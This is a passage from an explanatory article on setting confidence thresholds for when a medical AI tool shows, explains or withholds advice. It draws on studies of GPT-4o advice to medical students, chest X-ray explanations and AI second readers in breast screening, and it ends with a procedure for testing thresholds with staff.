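A tool can show its answer but withhold the explanation. The same formula gives a threshold for showing the explanation if G and D are the effects of adding it and s is set to zero.

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, measured these effects on 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in China. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, then could change the division after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the reasons for it, such as the symptoms that pointed to appendicitis. A student's accuracy is the percentage they gave to the right diagnosis.

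According to the paper's summary, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong. The threshold is then 4.6 / (4.3 + 4.6), or 52%. The paper is a draft, and its detailed results differ somewhat from these figures.

| | Gain when the AI is right | Loss when the AI is wrong | Threshold for explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students, summary | 4.3 | 4.6 | 52% |
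| All students, detailed results | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| Student's first diagnosis was right | 0.6 | 14.4 | 96% |
| Student's first diagnosis was wrong | 13.8 | 1.3 | 9% |

GPT-4o's overall accuracy is well above the thresholds for all students, so explanations helped on average. The last two rows differ much more than the drafts do. A student who already has the right diagnosis has almost nothing to gain from an explanation and a lot to lose, while a student with the wrong one should nearly always see it. The tool cannot distinguish these students, but collecting their answers first would at least show which ones disagree with it.

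Khanna and colleagues recommend explaining only when the AI's confidence is above 85%. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for explaining every time, but their other figures suggest that explaining every time is better. They put 45% of cases above the cutoff, with the AI right on 91% of those, so it must be right on about 59% of the rest, which is still above the accuracy at which explaining starts to help. If explanations have the same effect at every confidence level, restricting them to the confident cases would raise accuracy by only about 2.3 points. An 85% cutoff makes sense only if explanations of unsure advice do more harm than explanations in general, which the paper does not show.

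By contrast, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that explanations made people follow right advice more often but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice. If D is close to zero, the tool should explain every answer. But explanations can also be wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a test in which 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation or none. Explanations helped when they were about as correct as the AI's answer. A poor explanation of a right answer lowered performance, and a correct explanation beside a wrong answer led people to agree with the wrong answer. A confidence score for the answer does not show whether the explanation is poor.

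### When misses cost more than false alarms

Chow's rule in its simplest form treats every mistake as equally bad. In medicine, though, missing a disease often does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary test, so an answer of "absent" needs a much higher confidence threshold than an answer of "present".

Suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm a loss of 10 and a clinician's review a loss of 1. The clinician misses 10% of patients with the condition and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. The table gives the average loss for each option.

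| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers "absent" | 100 | 0 |
| AI answers "present" | 0 | 10 |
| Clinician decides | 11 | 1.5 |

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Answering "absent" has an expected cost of 100p, and passing the case to the clinician has an expected cost of 11p + 1.5(1 − p). These are equal when p is 1.7%. Answering "present" has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), which equals the clinician's when p is 44%. The AI should therefore clear patients whose risk is below 1.7%, flag those above 44% and pass the rest to the clinician. If a false alarm cost as much as a miss, the AI would pass on patients whose risk is between about 6% and 90%. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives the general formulas for both thresholds.

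When the tool can withhold advice, the same reasoning applies separately to warnings and reassurance. Suppose the camera-picture values of G and D hold for both kinds of advice, the abstention message has no effect, and a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. A correct warning is then ten times as valuable as correct reassurance. The tool should show a warning when the risk is above about 15%, show reassurance when it is below about 5%, and withhold advice in between. A warning at 15% risk is usually wrong, so its wording should make clear that the condition is only a possibility.

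The value of the abstention message also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' diagnoses were about as accurate with the message as without AI, which suggests that s is close to zero. But false negatives rose by seven points and false positives fell by seven. If half the conditions were present and a miss did ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm from mistakes would rise by about 15%. The rise in false negatives could be due to chance, but a trial that measures only total accuracy would not detect such a change.

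Many organisations cannot state these costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that does not need them. It limits how often the model may decline on each class, then chooses the thresholds that best separate the two classes within those limits.

### Limits on reviewers' time

Sometimes the threshold depends on how many cases people can review. If a hospital has 1,000 cases a day and clinicians can review 100, it should send them the 100 where review will help most. When people are equally accurate on every case, these are the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) proves that the best rule under such a limit has the same form as the best rule when each abstention carries a fixed penalty.

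Tied scores can make it impossible to withhold advice on a chosen number of cases. Ties are common with language models that round their confidence to 80% or 90%. If 60 cases score below 80% and another 200 score exactly 80%, no threshold withholds advice on exactly 100. The proof in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* handles this by choosing at random among the tied cases.

In the camera project, Bondi and colleagues also started from a limit, the share of pictures that people could check. They searched a grid of threshold pairs for the one with the highest expected accuracy within that limit. Accuracy kept improving as people checked more pictures, but even when people checked 1% of them, the expected accuracy of people and the AI together was higher than that of either alone.

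A limit on clinician time also implies a price for it. Suppose the clinician has time for 100 cases, which are those with confidence below 80%. The clinician is right on 90% of cases, and a mistake costs 100. Looking at one more case, with 80% confidence, would prevent a tenth of a mistake on average and save 10, so the limit implies a price of 10 per look. If a look actually costs 2, the hospital should pay for more clinician time until the threshold reaches 88%. *MOBA* (2019) notes that a method with a limit on refusals needs only the costs of the two kinds of mistake. This makes the method easier to apply, but it doesn't show whether the limit is sensible.

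People read every case whether or not they see the AI's advice, so withholding it adds only the extra time they need to read without it. The clinicians reading knee scans took 4.6 seconds longer per scan without AI. If that difference held, hiding the advice on 400 of 1,000 scans would add about half an hour of work.

### Threshold and workload in breast screening

A threshold can also create work at a later stage. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with Google's mammography AI. They used past mammograms from two London screening centres, covering 45,602 women after exclusions from an original 50,000. Each reader, human or AI, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Pairs of specialists then settle the doubtful cases, a step called arbitration. One centre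 arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every recall.

The AI's operating point, the score above which it recalls a woman, determines how often it disagrees with the human reader. Google's developers chose a separate operating point for each centre using 10,000 earlier cases from that centre, balancing cancers found, false recalls and arbitrations.

| | Arbitrates disagreements only | Arbitrates every recall |
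|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 3.9% of women | 11.3% of women |
| Arbitrations with a human and the AI | 9.4% of women | 13.8% of women |
| Estimated saving in reading time | 36% | 44% |

Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. With that assumption, their counts of readings and arbitrations give a smaller saving, about a third at each centre. The AI saves 1,000 readings for every 1,000 women, and each additional arbitration offsets five of them, so the saving would disappear if the AI's operating point raised the arbitration rate by 20 percentage points.

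A more sensitive setting would also find fewer extra cancers after arbitration than the AI's own results suggest. The researchers followed the women for at least three years to see who later received a diagnosis. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, though the AI had marked the wrong place in more than a third of the cases that the researchers could check. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 wrong recalls by the AI.

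Overall, the AI workflow was no worse than two human readers by the study's standard, but it did not find cancers earlier. A team that chose the threshold from the AI's accuracy alone would have expected earlier detection. An estimate of a threshold's effect has to include what people do with the cases they receive, just as G and D include how people respond to advice.

### Guarantees from a test sample

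A designer who cannot put a number on the harm of mistakes may instead promise a limit on errors, such as that no more than 1% of the advice shown will be wrong. The error rate on past cases is not enough to support this promise, because a small sample can contain few errors by luck.

Suppose a hospital picks a threshold in advance, then tests the AI on 300 past cases that score above it and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate for such cases were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. With three mistakes, the observed rate would be 1%, but the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 2.6%.

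The general method, which Geifman and El-Yaniv use, is to find the error rate b that satisfies

Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

Here n is the number of answers tested, k is the number of mistakes and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong about the limit. The left side is the probability of seeing k mistakes or fewer if the true error rate is b. In the 1,000-case example, the AI makes 30 mistakes on its 600 confident answers, so the observed error rate is 5% and the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 6.7%.

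Trying several thresholds on the same sample and keeping the best one weakens the guarantee, because one of them may have done well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by dividing δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, by the number of thresholds tried. A hospital that tries ten and wants 95% confidence overall needs 99.5% confidence in each. With no mistakes in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate then rises from 1% to about 1.75%. Their search needs few tries because it halves the range of possible thresholds at each step, so a sample of 5,000 cases takes 13.

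In a test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the error stayed below the guaranteed limit at all six target rates. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the right label was among the network's top five guesses in at least 98% of the cases it answered. The network answered almost 60% of the cases.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the tested ones. It does not cover each group of patients separately, and it applies to the AI's answers, not the final decisions.

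### A procedure for setting and checking the threshold

An organisation cannot tell from the model alone how a threshold will affect people, so it needs to run at least two trials with the staff who will use the tool.

1. **Check the scores.** Collect past cases with known answers that the developer did not use for training. Measure the AI's accuracy at each level of confidence, and repeat this for groups that differ in age or equipment.
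2. **Estimate G, D and s.** Give staff a random mixture of cases with advice, cases with an abstention message and cases with no AI, in random order so that tiredness does not affect one condition more than another. A separate group that never uses the tool gives a cleaner measure of unaided accuracy. Include enough cases where the AI is wrong, since D depends on those, but use the AI's usual accuracy when choosing the threshold. Record time, false negatives and false positives.
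3. **Set the threshold.** Apply (D + s) / (G + D), separately for warnings and reassurance if their costs differ. Check that staff can handle the cases without advice, and test on new cases whether the advice above the threshold meets any promised error rate.
4. **Compare three workflows.** On new cases, randomly assign staff to use the tool with the threshold, to see all the advice, or to work without AI. Judge the workflows by the final decisions.
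5. **Repeat after changes.** A new model, new staff or a different mix of cases can alter any of the three measurements.

The comparison in step 4 matters because the threshold can change how people respond to advice. Noti and Chen's participants followed advice more readily when they saw less of it. If people became twice as responsive to both right and wrong advice, G and D would double, and with the camera figures the best threshold would fall from 88% to 76%. A comparison with showing all the advice is also necessary, since a tool that beats working without AI may still hide more useful advice than harmful advice.

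Changes to equipment are easy to overlook in step 5. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI's performance. Only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system came from Siemens machines. In their study, the AI workflow found fewer cancers than human readers on Siemens images, though those images included only 35 cancers. Warren and colleagues suggest that screening centres may need to adjust or retrain the AI when they install it or upgrade their equipment.
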